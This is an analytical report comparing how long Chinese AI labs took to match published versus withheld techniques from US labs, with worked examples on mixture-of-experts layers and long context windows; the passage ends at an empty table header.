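# Did withheld AI techniques take Chinese labs longer to match than published ones?

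## What counts as disclosure and how a catch-up lag is measured

A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build large AI models. Building one takes many chips and a recipe, which consists of the model's architecture, training method, settings and data. Until about 2022, the leading labs published much of their recipes. Since then, they have often shown a new capability but kept the method secret.

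People who know the field well disagree about whether withholding a technique slows other labs down. The answer affects how much American labs should spend on guarding their methods. In this report, the originator is the lab that first shows a capability or technique, and a follower is a lab that later tries to match it. If secrecy works, Chinese followers should have needed longer to match the techniques that originators withheld than the ones they published.

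### Three views of what secrecy buys

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for secrecy in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. He wrote that within a few years, the algorithmic breakthroughs then under way would matter more than a computing cluster 10 or 100 times larger. He acknowledged that open models were already good, but attributed this to labs having published nearly everything until recently. Now that the leading labs had stopped doing so, he expected the gaps between labs and between countries to widen, with American labs years ahead if they could protect their secrets.

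He treated a year of algorithmic progress as worth about half an order of magnitude of computing power, or roughly a threefold gain. At that rate, a tenfold advantage in algorithms is about two years of progress, and a hundredfold advantage is about four. So he should expect a follower to take years to match a withheld technique, and the lag for a published one to depend mostly on the follower's money and chips.

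Aschenbrenner also thought the secrets were leaking. He described researchers discussing their work at San Francisco parties, and he expected American labs to leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. If a Chinese lab matches a withheld technique in three months, that does not refute him, because the technique may have leaked. It does count against a weaker and probably more common belief, that a lab can gain a long lead just by not publishing.

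Nathan Lambert, who trains open models at the Allen Institute for AI, took nearly the opposite view on 21 January 2025, the day after the Chinese lab DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1. In Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* (2025), he wrote that new technical recipes "normally aren't moats", because others either find them once they know they are possible or learn them through leaks. On this view, lags should be short whether or not a technique is published. Lambert has since named a possible exception. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), he suggested that closed labs could pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users. A rival without those users would gain little from reading the method.

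An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point treats algorithmic ideas as impossible to monopolise, but one of its examples is weak. Outside developers produced variants of Meta's LLaMA model within weeks of its leak in March 2023. They had the finished model, so they did not need to rediscover how Meta had trained it.

The think tank RAND takes a middle position. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) drew on 20 experts and listed 44 ways an adversary could obtain a lab's methods. They concluded that methods are harder to guard than a finished model because methods exist in code, documents, conversations and people's heads, but called the challenge "not intractable". The cheaper protections are ordinary good practice. The strongest would require isolated facilities, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel.

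The RAND team gave no figures for lags, so any prediction has to be inferred from two properties they use to describe a technique. One is observability, meaning how much outsiders can work out from the product. Anyone can notice that a reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers, but a subtle training trick may leave no trace. The other is shelf life, which runs from weeks to years and depends on how soon somebody else finds the same technique or a better one. Withheld techniques should then have very uneven lags, with short ones for techniques that outsiders can work out from the product and long ones for the rest. This view is the hardest of the three to test on a handful of cases, because almost any pattern of lags will fit it unless someone judges how observable each technique was before looking at the dates.

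### A scale for disclosure

"Published" and "secret" are too coarse for the comparison, because most releases fall between them. The disclosure grade used here has five steps.

| Grade | What the originator makes public | What a follower still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Method, settings, and code or weights | Often the training data, and the engineering to run it all at scale |
| 2 | Method, but no code or weights | The above, plus a working implementation |
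| 3 | Some components of the method | How the parts fit together, and the missing parts |
| 4 | The capability, but not the recipe | The method, with the model's behaviour as a clue |
| 5 | Results only; the recipe and the model both stay inside | The method, knowing little more than that it worked |

Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and a model has open weights when its developer lets anyone download them. This discloses a lot, but not the full training method. DeepSeek released R1's weights under a permissive licence and described four stages of training, which earns grade 1. But Interconnects listed three things that were missing: the training data, which Lambert called "absolutely crucial", the exact form of the rewards, and the software that ran the training.

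The line between grades 4 and 5 matters because of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. DeepSeek did this openly with R1, using its answers to improve existing smaller open-weight models. Distillation requires access to the stronger model's outputs but no knowledge of how that model was made. Rivals can therefore use it when a lab sells access to a model and hides the method, but not when the lab keeps the model to itself. How much Chinese labs have relied on distillation is disputed.

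The disclosure grade that counts is the one that applied while the follower was working, because an originator can change how much it discloses. It may withhold its code at first and release it months later, or publish one model in full and say almost nothing about the next. If a lab hides a method for six months, then publishes it, and a follower catches up in month eight, the eight-month lag is mostly a lag under secrecy, even though the paper is now public.

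The first lab to match a withheld technique may publish its own method, which makes the technique easier for later labs to match. After DeepSeek described how it trained R1, other labs had a workable recipe for a reasoning model, even though OpenAI, which had shown such a model first, had still not published its own. Lambert wrote in November 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025) that many Chinese companies had needed only six months to roughly reach the level of the best open models, and that some had begun building large models only after DeepSeek's success. For a withheld technique, the first follower's lag is therefore the informative one, because later followers may have simply read the first follower's paper.

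### Where the clock starts and stops

Estimates of how long followers take to catch up vary widely, partly because people time different events. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) puts the usual lag at "a few months or years". *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists measuring America's lead among its open research questions.

A catch-up lag can start when the originator announces a result, when it publishes the method, or when the public can first use the model. The lag can end when a follower first uses the technique, at a claimed match, or at a measured match. In a claimed match, the follower says, based on its own scores, that it has equalled the originator. A measured match is dated by the first follower model that outside tests place level with the originator's.

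In an invented case, Lab A announces a new capability on 1 January, with a demonstration but no paper, and opens the model to the public on 1 April. On 1 March, Lab B releases a small model that uses the same technique. On 1 June, it says that its flagship equals Lab A's model. On 1 October, it releases the first model that outside testers rank level with Lab A's.

| Clock starts | First use (1 March) | Claimed match (1 June) | Measured match (1 October) |
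|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement (1 January) | 2 months | 5 months | 9 months |
| Public access (1 April) | −1 month | 2 months | 6 months |

Someone who thinks secrecy is futile can report a lag of two months, and someone who thinks it works can report nine, both using correct dates. The table has no lag measured from publication because Lab A never published. Lags measured that way therefore can't be used to compare published and withheld techniques.

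This report measures a catch-up lag from the originator's first public showing of a capability to a follower's match, and it keeps claimed matches separate from measured ones. The first showing is the most even-handed starting point because it happens at every grade of disclosure. The choice of starting point still changes the lag by months in real cases. OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, according to data from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. The date of the first showing is also not the date the originator got the capability working. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it.

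Labs tend to claim a match too early. When the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026, it published scores on 35 benchmarks, or standard sets of questions and tasks. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, then seven weeks old, on 30 of them. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) combined some of Moonshot's scores with outside results and placed Kimi K3 between two OpenAI models released in February and March, a lag of four to five months. The analyst also noted that Moonshot's list included no long-context tests and no serious mathematics.

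Benchmarks can make a follower's lag look shorter than it is. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* compared open-weight models with closed ones on 17 benchmarks. The open models trailed by roughly four to six months on benchmarks with public questions, and by eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, deliberately or not, so a match on public benchmarks alone may not mean the follower has caught up.

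### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Most measured matches rely on some way of adding up many tests. No single benchmark lasts long enough to do the job, because within a year or two the best models answer nearly everything on it correctly and it stops telling them apart. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by placing models and benchmarks on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which rests on one equation:

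score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how sharply scores rise as capability grows. The S-shaped function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the benchmark's difficulty should score 73%, and with a slope of 2 it should score 88%.

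Ho and colleagues used a computer to find the values of C, D and α whose predictions came closest to 1,324 real scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be placed on the same scale if other models were tested on benchmarks from both sets. The scale has no natural zero or unit; adding ten to every capability and every difficulty, for example, leaves all the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 by convention. It gives no score to a model with fewer than four benchmark results. The index now draws on 41 benchmarks, and its code is public. Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, paid for the original paper.

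Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't fully describe a model's ability. Anthropic's models did better than the equation predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's did better than predicted on the image benchmark. A model that excels at one thing can still get a mediocre ECI. The index therefore suits general-purpose language models but is of little use for protein-structure predictors or video generators, which have to be compared using tests made for their field.

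A second weakness is that Epoch AI refits the whole index as new results arrive, which changes old scores and can change the measured lag. In its comparison of American and Chinese models, with data up to December 2025, Epoch AI counted two models as level if they were within one point. DeepSeek-V3.2 then scored 144.6 and OpenAI's o3 scored 146.8, so DeepSeek had not caught up. In the data Epoch AI published in May 2026, the same two models scored 146.5 and 147.3, which counts as a match. The scores also have margins of error of several points.

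The test for "level" matters about as much. In that May 2026 analysis, Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four months on average if a model counts as caught up once the older leader is no longer significantly better. On the same data, the lag is six months if the follower has to score strictly higher. The choice of index can matter more than either. For Kimi K3, scaling01 found a gap of 4.4 to 5.3 months using the ECI, and 1.2 to 1.6 months using a rival index, compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, that gives more weight to agent tasks and short coding problems.

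### Looking back and looking forward

Those figures for Kimi K3 are backward-looking gaps, which measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. Most published estimates are of this kind, including Epoch AI's average of seven months between American and Chinese models since 2023. A forward-looking gap is a forecast of how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. The catch-up lag for a particular model is the forward-looking gap measured afterwards, as the time the follower actually took to match that model.

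The time since the leader passed the follower's present level equals the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level only if both improve at the same speed. If the leader improves faster, the first measure, the backward-looking gap, understates the second. Suppose a follower is 7 ECI points behind, and the leader gains 14 points a year while the follower gains 10. The leader passed the follower's present level six months ago (7/14 of a year), but the follower will need a little over eight months (7/10 of a year) to reach the leader's present level. In July 2026 scaling01 put the backward-looking gap for Chinese models at about five months, but projected that they would need 11 months from the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview to match it.

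The same gap in points can also represent different lengths of time, because the rate of progress changes. Epoch AI found that the leading ECI score rose by 6 points a year among models without explicit reasoning, and by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. A 7-point gap equals 14 months at the earlier rate but six months at the later one. Comparing a lag from 2023 with one from 2025 therefore mixes the effect of disclosure with a change in the whole field's rate of progress.

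### Why American followers matter

Chinese labs have fewer chips, so they may take a long time to match a technique even if it was published. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reported that Anthropic alone spent over ten times more on computing power in 2025 than the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* also describes access to computing power as a constraint on Chinese labs, especially start-ups.

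Compute and training methods can partly substitute for each other. Epoch AI estimates that training took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4 in 2023 and about 4 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-R1 less than two years later. R1 used roughly a fifth as much compute, yet it scores 13 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Better methods account for much of that improvement.

Comparing Chinese labs with American followers helps to separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of limited resources. The American followers also lacked the originator's recipe, but the largest of them had plenty of chips. Suppose American followers take four months to match a published technique and eight to match a withheld one, while Chinese followers take six and ten. The Chinese labs are two months slower on both kinds of technique, which would suggest a difference in chips, money or staff. Both groups take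 four months longer to match the withheld technique, which would suggest that secrecy slowed them.

Real comparisons are harder to interpret because researchers move between American labs and live in the same few neighbourhoods, so an unpublished recipe may still reach American rivals by word of mouth. If an American lab matches a technique quickly and a Chinese lab matches it slowly, the Chinese lab may have lacked chips, or it may have missed what researchers shared at the parties Aschenbrenner described.

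## Mixture-of-experts models: a method published in full

In a mixture-of-experts model, only a small part of the network works on each piece of text. A lab can therefore give the model many more parameters, or weights, without a matching rise in the computation needed to run it, which appeals to labs short of chips. Google adapted the design to large language models and published nearly all the details in 2020 and January 2021. Chinese labs were using it by March 2021, but they had no model near the frontier until 2024.

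### How the layer works

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes in information from other tokens, and then a feed-forward network processes each token separately. In an ordinary, or dense, model, each layer has one feed-forward network that processes every token. A mixture-of-experts layer has several of these networks, called experts, and a small router that chooses which experts process each token.

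The router multiplies the token's internal representation, x, by a learned matrix to get one score per expert, then converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. The token goes to the k experts with the highest probabilities. The layer's output, y, is the sum of what those experts produce, each weighted by its probability:

y = Σ pᵢ(x) × Eᵢ(x), summed over the k chosen experts

Here pᵢ(x) is the router's probability for expert i and Eᵢ(x) is that expert's output. Suppose a layer has 8 experts and k = 2, and the router gives expert 3 a probability of 0.45 and expert 6 a probability of 0.30. The other six share the remaining 0.25, and the layer does not run them on this token, so the output is 0.45 × E₃(x) + 0.30 × E₆(x). Some versions rescale the two weights to sum to 1, which makes them 0.60 and 0.40.

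Suppose the model has 2 billion parameters outside the experts, and each of the 8 experts adds 1 billion, counted across all layers. The model has 10 billion parameters in total, but each token uses only 4 billion of them (the 2 billion outside the experts and 1 billion for each of two experts). The computation per token depends mostly on these active parameters, so the model needs about as much computation as a dense model with 4 billion parameters, although the chips still have to hold all 10 billion in memory.

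Left alone, the router tends to send most tokens to a few experts. Those experts get most of the training, while the rest learn little. The experts usually sit on different chips, so a popular one also keeps the other chips waiting. The usual remedy is to add a penalty to the quantity that training minimises. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, gave it this form:

balancing loss = α × N × Σ fᵢ × Pᵢ, summed over all N experts

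Here fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i, Pᵢ is the average probability the router gives it, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With 8 experts and one expert per token, an even split makes every fᵢ and Pᵢ equal to 1/8, and the loss is α. If the router sends every token to one expert with probability 1, the loss is 8α. The formula uses both quantities because fᵢ is a count, which training cannot adjust in small steps, whereas Pᵢ changes smoothly. The penalty pushes Pᵢ down more strongly when fᵢ is larger.

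### What Google published

The idea of a mixture of experts dates from 1991, and a team led by Google's Noam Shazeer showed in 2017 that it worked in large language and translation models. *GShard* (Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) built it into the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, at a much larger scale. The GShard model had 600 billion parameters and translated 100 languages into English. It averaged 44.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, against 36.9 for a dense model with 2.3 billion parameters. Training it took about 22 core-years on Google's TPU chips, compared with 235 for the dense model.

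The GShard paper, from June 2020, gave the routing procedure line by line, along with the model sizes and training times. The training data came from a private Google collection of translated web pages. The system relied on an extension to XLA, a compiler that turns model code into instructions for chips. The team ran it on 2,048 TPU cores. GShard fits grade 2 on the disclosure scale, which covers published methods without a usable release.

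*Switch Transformers* followed in January 2021 with a model of 1.6 trillion parameters. Fedus and colleagues simplified the router by sending each token to one expert rather than two. They also published the settings that kept training stable, such as starting with weights drawn from a much narrower range and using higher numerical precision only inside the router. The paper included pseudocode and a link to working code, and Google later released trained models, so the method is grade 1.

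Even so, an outside lab could not simply run the code on its own machines. The code used Mesh TensorFlow, a Google library for spreading a model over many chips, and was designed for TPUs. TPU software needs to know the size of every array in advance, so each expert could take only a fixed number of tokens, and any extra tokens skipped the layer. *FastMoE* (He, Qiu and colleagues, 2021) complained that the only system able to train such models at scale depended on Google's private hardware and software. It also described that system as not yet publicly available, which overlooks the code linked from the Switch paper, but that code was of little use to a lab with Nvidia GPUs.

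### The Chinese response

Two Chinese groups had GPU versions by March 2021. One group (He et al.), from Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the company Recurrent AI, released FastMoE as open-source software for PyTorch, the framework most researchers used. A layer written with PyTorch's ordinary operations reached less than 5% of a GPU's peak speed, so the group wrote low-level code that batched all the tokens sent to the same expert. Researchers could then convert an existing model to a mixture-of-experts model with two lines of code. The published tests were small, and the test of scaling across machines used at most eight GPUs.

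In *M6*, Lin, Men and colleagues (2021) described Alibaba's Chinese model for text and images, which had a 100-billion-parameter version with 1,024 experts. They noted that the original design required Mesh TensorFlow and TPUs, so they ran theirs on GPUs with an in-house framework called Whale. The paper's scores for answering questions about images, captioning them and matching them to text all came from smaller, dense versions. The paper therefore shows that Alibaba could build a mixture-of-experts model, but offers little evidence of how good it was.

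In May, Yang, Lin and colleagues scaled Alibaba's design to 1 trillion parameters on 480 Nvidia V100 GPUs (*M6-T*, 2021). They cut the range of the starting weights by a factor of 10, a detail of Google's recipe for which they cited Fedus and colleagues. On 1 June, the Beijing Academy announced Wu Dao 2.0, with 1.75 trillion parameters. Global Times reported that this broke the record set by Switch Transformer (*Beijing AI academy unveils world's largest pre-trained deep learning model*, 2021). By October, Alibaba had described how to train models with several trillion parameters (*M6-10T*, 2021).

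| First Chinese showing | What it was | Months after GShard | Months after Switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | FastMoE and M6's 100-billion-parameter version | 9 | 2 |
| May 2021 | M6-T, 1 trillion parameters | 11 | 4 |
| June 2021 | Wu Dao 2.0, 1.75 trillion parameters | 12 | 5 |

The lag to first use was nine months, counting from GShard, which first showed the design in a very large transformer. Counting from Switch, it was two months, but that understates the lag because Chinese labs could have started work from GShard. Counting from Shazeer's January 2017 paper, it was just over four years, though few labs anywhere used the design for most of that time. Fedus and colleagues attributed this to the design's complexity, unstable training and the overhead of moving data between chips. They added that dense models had been doing so well that few people had reason to try anything else.

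The technique was published but its software had to be rewritten, and other American labs that adopted it first used it at about the same time as Chinese labs. Yang and colleagues cited one other GPU implementation, BASE Layers, which a Facebook team also published in March 2021. *DeepSpeed-MoE* (2022) reports that by January 2022 Microsoft had used its own training system for a 10-billion-parameter translation model covering 50 languages.

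### Why early use did not produce a frontier model

Wu Dao 2.0 beat Switch Transformer on parameter count, but that is a poor measure of capability for mixture-of-experts models, because adding experts raises the count without adding computation per token. In Google's own results, the 1.6-trillion-parameter Switch model used about a seventh as much computation per sequence as T5-XXL, an older dense Google model with 11 billion parameters. It scored 87.7 on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test. A Switch model a quarter of its size that used about seven times as much computation per sequence scored 89.6. Even Zeta Alpha's *FastMoE and Wu Dao 2.0* (2021), an admiring interview with two FastMoE authors, cautioned that the number of parameters "is not a success by itself".

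The early Chinese models also had little training. According to a footnote in *M6-T*, the trillion-parameter model ran for only 30,000 steps because computing resources were limited and the systems were unstable. At the batch size given in the paper, that is about 115 million image-text pairs. Each pair had fewer than 128 words, so the model was trained on at most 15 billion words of text. Google trained each GShard model on a trillion tokens. Seven months after the launch of Wu Dao 2.0, *DeepSpeed-MoE* noted that results from large-scale training with FastMoE, the software used to train the model, were still not available.

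Even a perfect copy of Google's work would not have led the field in 2021. The Switch model that used more computation scored 87.5 on the SuperGLUE language tests partway through its training, below the 89.3 of the dense T5. Google had published a way to get more from a given amount of computation. A lab still needed enough chips, good data and the other ingredients of a strong general model, and by 2023 the leading labs were keeping much of that to themselves. OpenAI's GPT-4, which reportedly used the mixture-of-experts design, came out 33 months after GShard, so American labs also seem to have been slow to turn the technique into a leading model.

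It is hard to say how much each of these obstacles delayed Chinese labs, but secrecy about the mixture-of-experts layer itself did not delay them, because they had working versions in 2021.

### What DeepSeek added

DeepSeek started from Google's published design. In *DeepSeekMoE*, Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024) identified two inefficiencies in it. With only 8 or 16 experts, each one has to store many unrelated kinds of knowledge. Several experts also learn the same things, because all kinds of tokens need some common knowledge.

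To address the first problem, they split each expert into smaller ones and used proportionally more of them per token. The earlier layer, with 8 experts and k = 2, allows 28 different pairs. Splitting each expert into four gives 32 small experts, 8 of which process each token. The amount of computation is unchanged, but there are now about 10.5 million possible combinations, so each expert can be more specialised.

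For the second problem, Dai and colleagues set aside one or more shared experts that process every token, leaving the others free to specialise. When they switched off the shared expert in a trained model and used one more ordinary expert instead, prediction error on the Pile, a large text collection, rose from 1.808 to 2.414. They credited the prototype of the shared expert to the Microsoft team behind *DeepSpeed-MoE*, another case of a Chinese lab building on openly published American work.

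| DeepSeekMoE model | Compared with | Computation used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | GShard design, same size | The same | Lower error (1.808 against 1.867) |
| 2 billion | GShard design, experts 1.5 times larger | 74% | Equal error |
| 16 billion | DeepSeek's dense 7-billion model | 40% | Similar overall |
| 145 billion | DeepSeek's dense 67-billion model | 28.5% | Similar overall |

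The comparisons with GShard are the best controlled because the models had the same training data and settings, though they were small and DeepSeek ran the tests itself. The 16-billion-parameter model performed similarly overall to the dense one but did worse on some tests. It scored higher on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall (64.8 to 59.7), but lower on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams (45.0 to 48.2). It also has more than twice as many parameters to hold in memory.

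DeepSeek's other change concerned the balancing loss. A strong balancing penalty spreads tokens evenly among experts but can conflict with the model's main task, for example when the best expert for a token is already busy. Alibaba had encountered this problem in 2021, when Yang and colleagues trained one model with the loss and one without. The model without it predicted its training text slightly better (2.645 against 2.694, where lower is better), even though it spread tokens less evenly.

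*Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) introduced a way to balance the load without the penalty. Each expert gets a bias, a number added to its router score when the model chooses experts. After every batch of training text, the method lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises that of underloaded ones. If two experts score 0.30 and 0.28 for a token, and the first has been overloaded, a bias of −0.03 on the first is enough to send the token to the second. In tests on models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, the method gave better performance and better balance than the usual penalty. DeepSeek-V3 still kept a small penalty to prevent extreme imbalance within a single sequence, according to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025).

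### DeepSeek-V2, V3 and the second lag

DeepSeek-V2, released in May 2024, had 236 billion parameters, of which 21 billion were active for each token. DeepSeek-V3, released that December, had 671 billion, with 37 billion active. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) puts V3's computation at about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 394 billion for a dense model with 72 billion parameters and 2,448 billion for one with 405 billion. The tenfold saving described in the paper applies only to the comparison with the larger dense model, since V3 uses about a third less computation than the smaller one.

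According to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), V3 equalled or exceeded GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet after 2.788 million hours of training on Nvidia H800 chips, at a cost of about $5.5 million. That cost was roughly what known rules would suggest, though it surprised many people. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) found that standard formulas, given V3's size and training data, predict about 2.5 million hours.

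The expert layers account for only part of V3's success. V3 also used a more compact form of attention, which DeepSeek had introduced in V2, and was trained to predict several tokens at once. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) has whole sections on low-precision arithmetic and on moving data between chips while they compute. Moving data this way addressed one of the obstacles Fedus and colleagues had named almost four years earlier.

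V3 arrived 54 months after GShard but only seven months after GPT-4o, whose recipe OpenAI had withheld. These lags measure different things, so comparing them does not show that secrecy helps followers catch up. The 54 months run from one lab's technique to another lab's competitive general-purpose model, and most of what happened in between had nothing to do with learning how a router works. For the published technique, the nine months to first use is the more relevant figure. There is no date for when Chinese models measurably matched GShard or Switch, because the early ones worked on different tasks and no outside test showed them to be level with Google's.

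The design has since become common among large open-weight models from China. DeepSeek kept it in V3.2, released in December 2025, which activates 37 billion of its 685 billion parameters, according to *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023, since updated). Moonshot's Kimi K2 and the largest open models in Alibaba's Qwen3 and Zhipu's GLM-4.5 families, all from 2025, are also mixtures of experts. The exact share of leading Chinese models in 2026 that use the design is harder to determine, because a lab that sells access to a model without releasing its weights can keep the architecture secret.

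## Long context windows: published methods and undisclosed products

A model's context window is the most text it can handle at once, including both the user's input and the model's reply. A long window lets a model read a whole book or codebase and gives reasoning models room to work through a problem before they answer. In March 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 handled at most about 32,000 tokens. Anthropic's Claude reached 100,000 that May, and Google's Gemini 1.5 reached 1 million in February 2024. Neither Anthropic nor Google explained how, but other researchers, some of them Chinese, had published ways to lengthen the window.

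### Why long inputs are hard

In the attention step, a model computes a query, a key and a value for each token, each a list of numbers. It compares each token's query with the other tokens' keys to get attention scores, which set how much of each token's value to mix in. With n tokens there are about n² scores, so ten times the text takes about a hundred times the work. A text of 100,000 tokens needs about 10 billion scores, and a text of 1 million needs about a trillion. *Qwen2.5-1M Technical Report* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that attention can take over 90% of the processing time at a million tokens.

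The other difficulty is word order. Attention by itself ignores it, so the model needs a signal of each token's position, and it performs badly at positions that didn't occur in training. In *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023) tested Meta's LLaMA, which was trained on texts of up to 2,048 tokens. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 7.2 at that length to over 1,000 at twice that length, about as bad as an untrained model. It could not answer a question at position 3,000 even when the answer was only 100 tokens earlier.

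### Rotary position embedding

LLaMA, Alibaba's Qwen models and Zhipu's GLM-4 all mark token positions with a Chinese method, rotary position embedding (RoPE). Su, Lu and colleagues (2021) described it that April in *RoFormer*. They worked at the Chinese company Zhuiyi Technology, according to Modular's *Rotary Position Embedding (RoPE)*. Su had already explained the idea in blog posts, and it was popular among Chinese language researchers before the open research group EleutherAI wrote a guide for a wider audience.

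RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as a point on a plane. It then rotates the point around the origin by an angle that depends on the token's position:

angle = m × θⱼ, where θⱼ = 10000^(−2j/d)

Here m is the position, j numbers the pairs from zero, and d is the length of the query or key. When the model compares a query at position m with a key at position n, the positions affect the score only through the difference m − n. A token five places back therefore has the same positional relation to the current token anywhere in the text.

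Each pair rotates at its own speed. In the smallest LLaMA, d is 128. The fastest pair completes a turn about every six tokens, while the slowest needs about 54,000. Over 2,048 tokens, the slowest pair turns by only 14 degrees, so training at that length includes no larger angles for that pair. Chen and colleagues also showed that a sum of many such rotations can stay small within the training range and become very large outside it. In one example, the scores stayed between about −1 and 1 up to position 2,048, then rose above 8,000.

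### Position Interpolation and YaRN

Chen and colleagues, who worked at Meta, published their remedy in June 2023. Position Interpolation squeezes the positions of a long text into the range the model already knows:

new position = m × L / L′

To extend a window from L = 2,048 tokens to L′ = 8,192, the model multiplies every position by L/L′, which is a quarter. The token at position 6,000 moves to position 1,500, and neighbouring tokens are 0.25 apart instead of 1. Fractional positions cause no difficulty because the model encodes each position as a rotation, and a rotation can be by any angle.

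The model still needs a little further training to adjust to the closer spacing. After 1,000 steps, the smallest LLaMA had a perplexity of 6.95 on texts of 8,192 tokens. Without the rescaling, 10,000 steps of training on long texts extended its usable window only from 2,048 to 2,560 tokens. The method lowers accuracy on short texts. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the model's score fell from 76.1 to 73.2 with the 8,192-token window, and to 64.7 with a 32,768-token one.

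Just before Meta's release, a pseudonymous developer called kaiokendev published the same idea in a blog post, after using it to extend a model's context window from about 2,000 to 8,000 tokens. People outside the large labs could evidently come up with the idea.

*YaRN* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023) improved on Position Interpolation that September. Position Interpolation slows all the pairs equally, which blurs the fast ones that help the model tell neighbouring tokens apart. YaRN leaves a pair alone if it completes more than 32 turns within the original window, slows it by the full factor if it completes less than one, and slows pairs in between by an intermediate amount. It also adjusts how sharply attention focuses on the highest scores. With 600 steps of training, the team extended the context window of Meta's Llama 2 from about 4,000 tokens to 128,000. They noted that Alibaba's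 Qwen 7B already used a related method, which had first appeared in a Reddit post.

### Ring Attention

These methods fix the position problem, but a long text still has to fit in memory. *Ring Attention with Blockwise Transformers for Near-Infinite Context* (Liu, Zaharia and Abbeel, 2023) calculated that 100 million tokens would take over 1,000 gigabytes even in a modest model, while a chip typically had less than 100 gigabytes.

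Ring Attention, published in October 2023, splits the text among many chips arranged in a ring. Each chip keeps the queries for its own stretch and passes keys and values to the next chip. After a full circuit, each chip has compared its queries with every key. The chips compute while they send and receive, so the transfers need not slow them down. The maximum length grows with the number of chips. On 32 Nvidia A100s, a model with 7 billion parameters could train on about 4 million tokens at once, compared with 128,000 for the best earlier method. This shows only that 4 million tokens fit in memory, not that a model would make good use of them. The number of attention scores also still grows with the square of the length.

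RoPE, YaRN and Ring Attention all came with public code, which puts them at grade 1 on the disclosure scale. Position Interpolation is at least grade 2, and its formula requires only a small change to existing code. So by October 2023, four months before Gemini 1.5, any lab could read how to extend the range of positions a model handles with little compute, and how to spread a million-token text over many chips.

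### What Anthropic and Google disclosed

Anthropic's *Introducing 100K Context Windows* (11 May 2023) announced that Claude's context window had grown from 9,000 tokens to 100,000, or about 75,000 English words. In a demonstration, Anthropic changed one line of *The Great Gatsby*, and a Claude model found it in 22 seconds. The post describes uses for the longer window but not how Anthropic extended it.

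Google opened Gemini 1.5 Pro's million-token window to selected developers on 15 February 2024 (Google, 2024). The standard window was 128,000 tokens. *Our next-generation model* (Pichai and Hassabis) credits the increase to "a series of machine learning innovations" but does not name them. It discloses that the model is a mixture of experts and lists Google's earlier papers on that design. But that design reduces the computation in the feed-forward networks and does not address the number of attention scores or unfamiliar positions. Both announcements are grade 4 on the long window because they showed the capability without disclosing the method.

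### Converting characters to tokens

Chinese companies often advertised their context windows in characters, and the number of characters per token depends on how a model divides text. Baichuan, a Beijing start-up, listed the window of its Baichuan2-192K model as 192,000 tokens or about 350,000 characters, which is about 1.8 characters per token. *ChatGLM* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Zhipu, equates a million tokens with about 2 million characters. At those rates, Moonshot AI's chatbot Kimi, which accepted 200,000 characters at launch, had a window of about 100,000 to 110,000 tokens, just enough to match Claude's.

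Converting tokens to characters can also make a follower's progress look greater. Pandaily's *Baichuan Launches the Model with the World’s Longest Context Window* puts the context window of Baichuan's model at 4.4 times that of Claude 2, measured in characters. In tokens the ratio is only 1.9. The ratios differ because Claude 2 fitted only about 80,000 Chinese characters into its 100,000 tokens, according to Adminso's *Baichuan Intelligent launches the Baihuan2-192K large model*. The character ratio is more useful to someone with a long Chinese document, but the token ratio is fairer for comparing techniques because the number of tokens determines how much attention computation the model does.

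### The two lags

| Step | Follower | Date | Window in tokens | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
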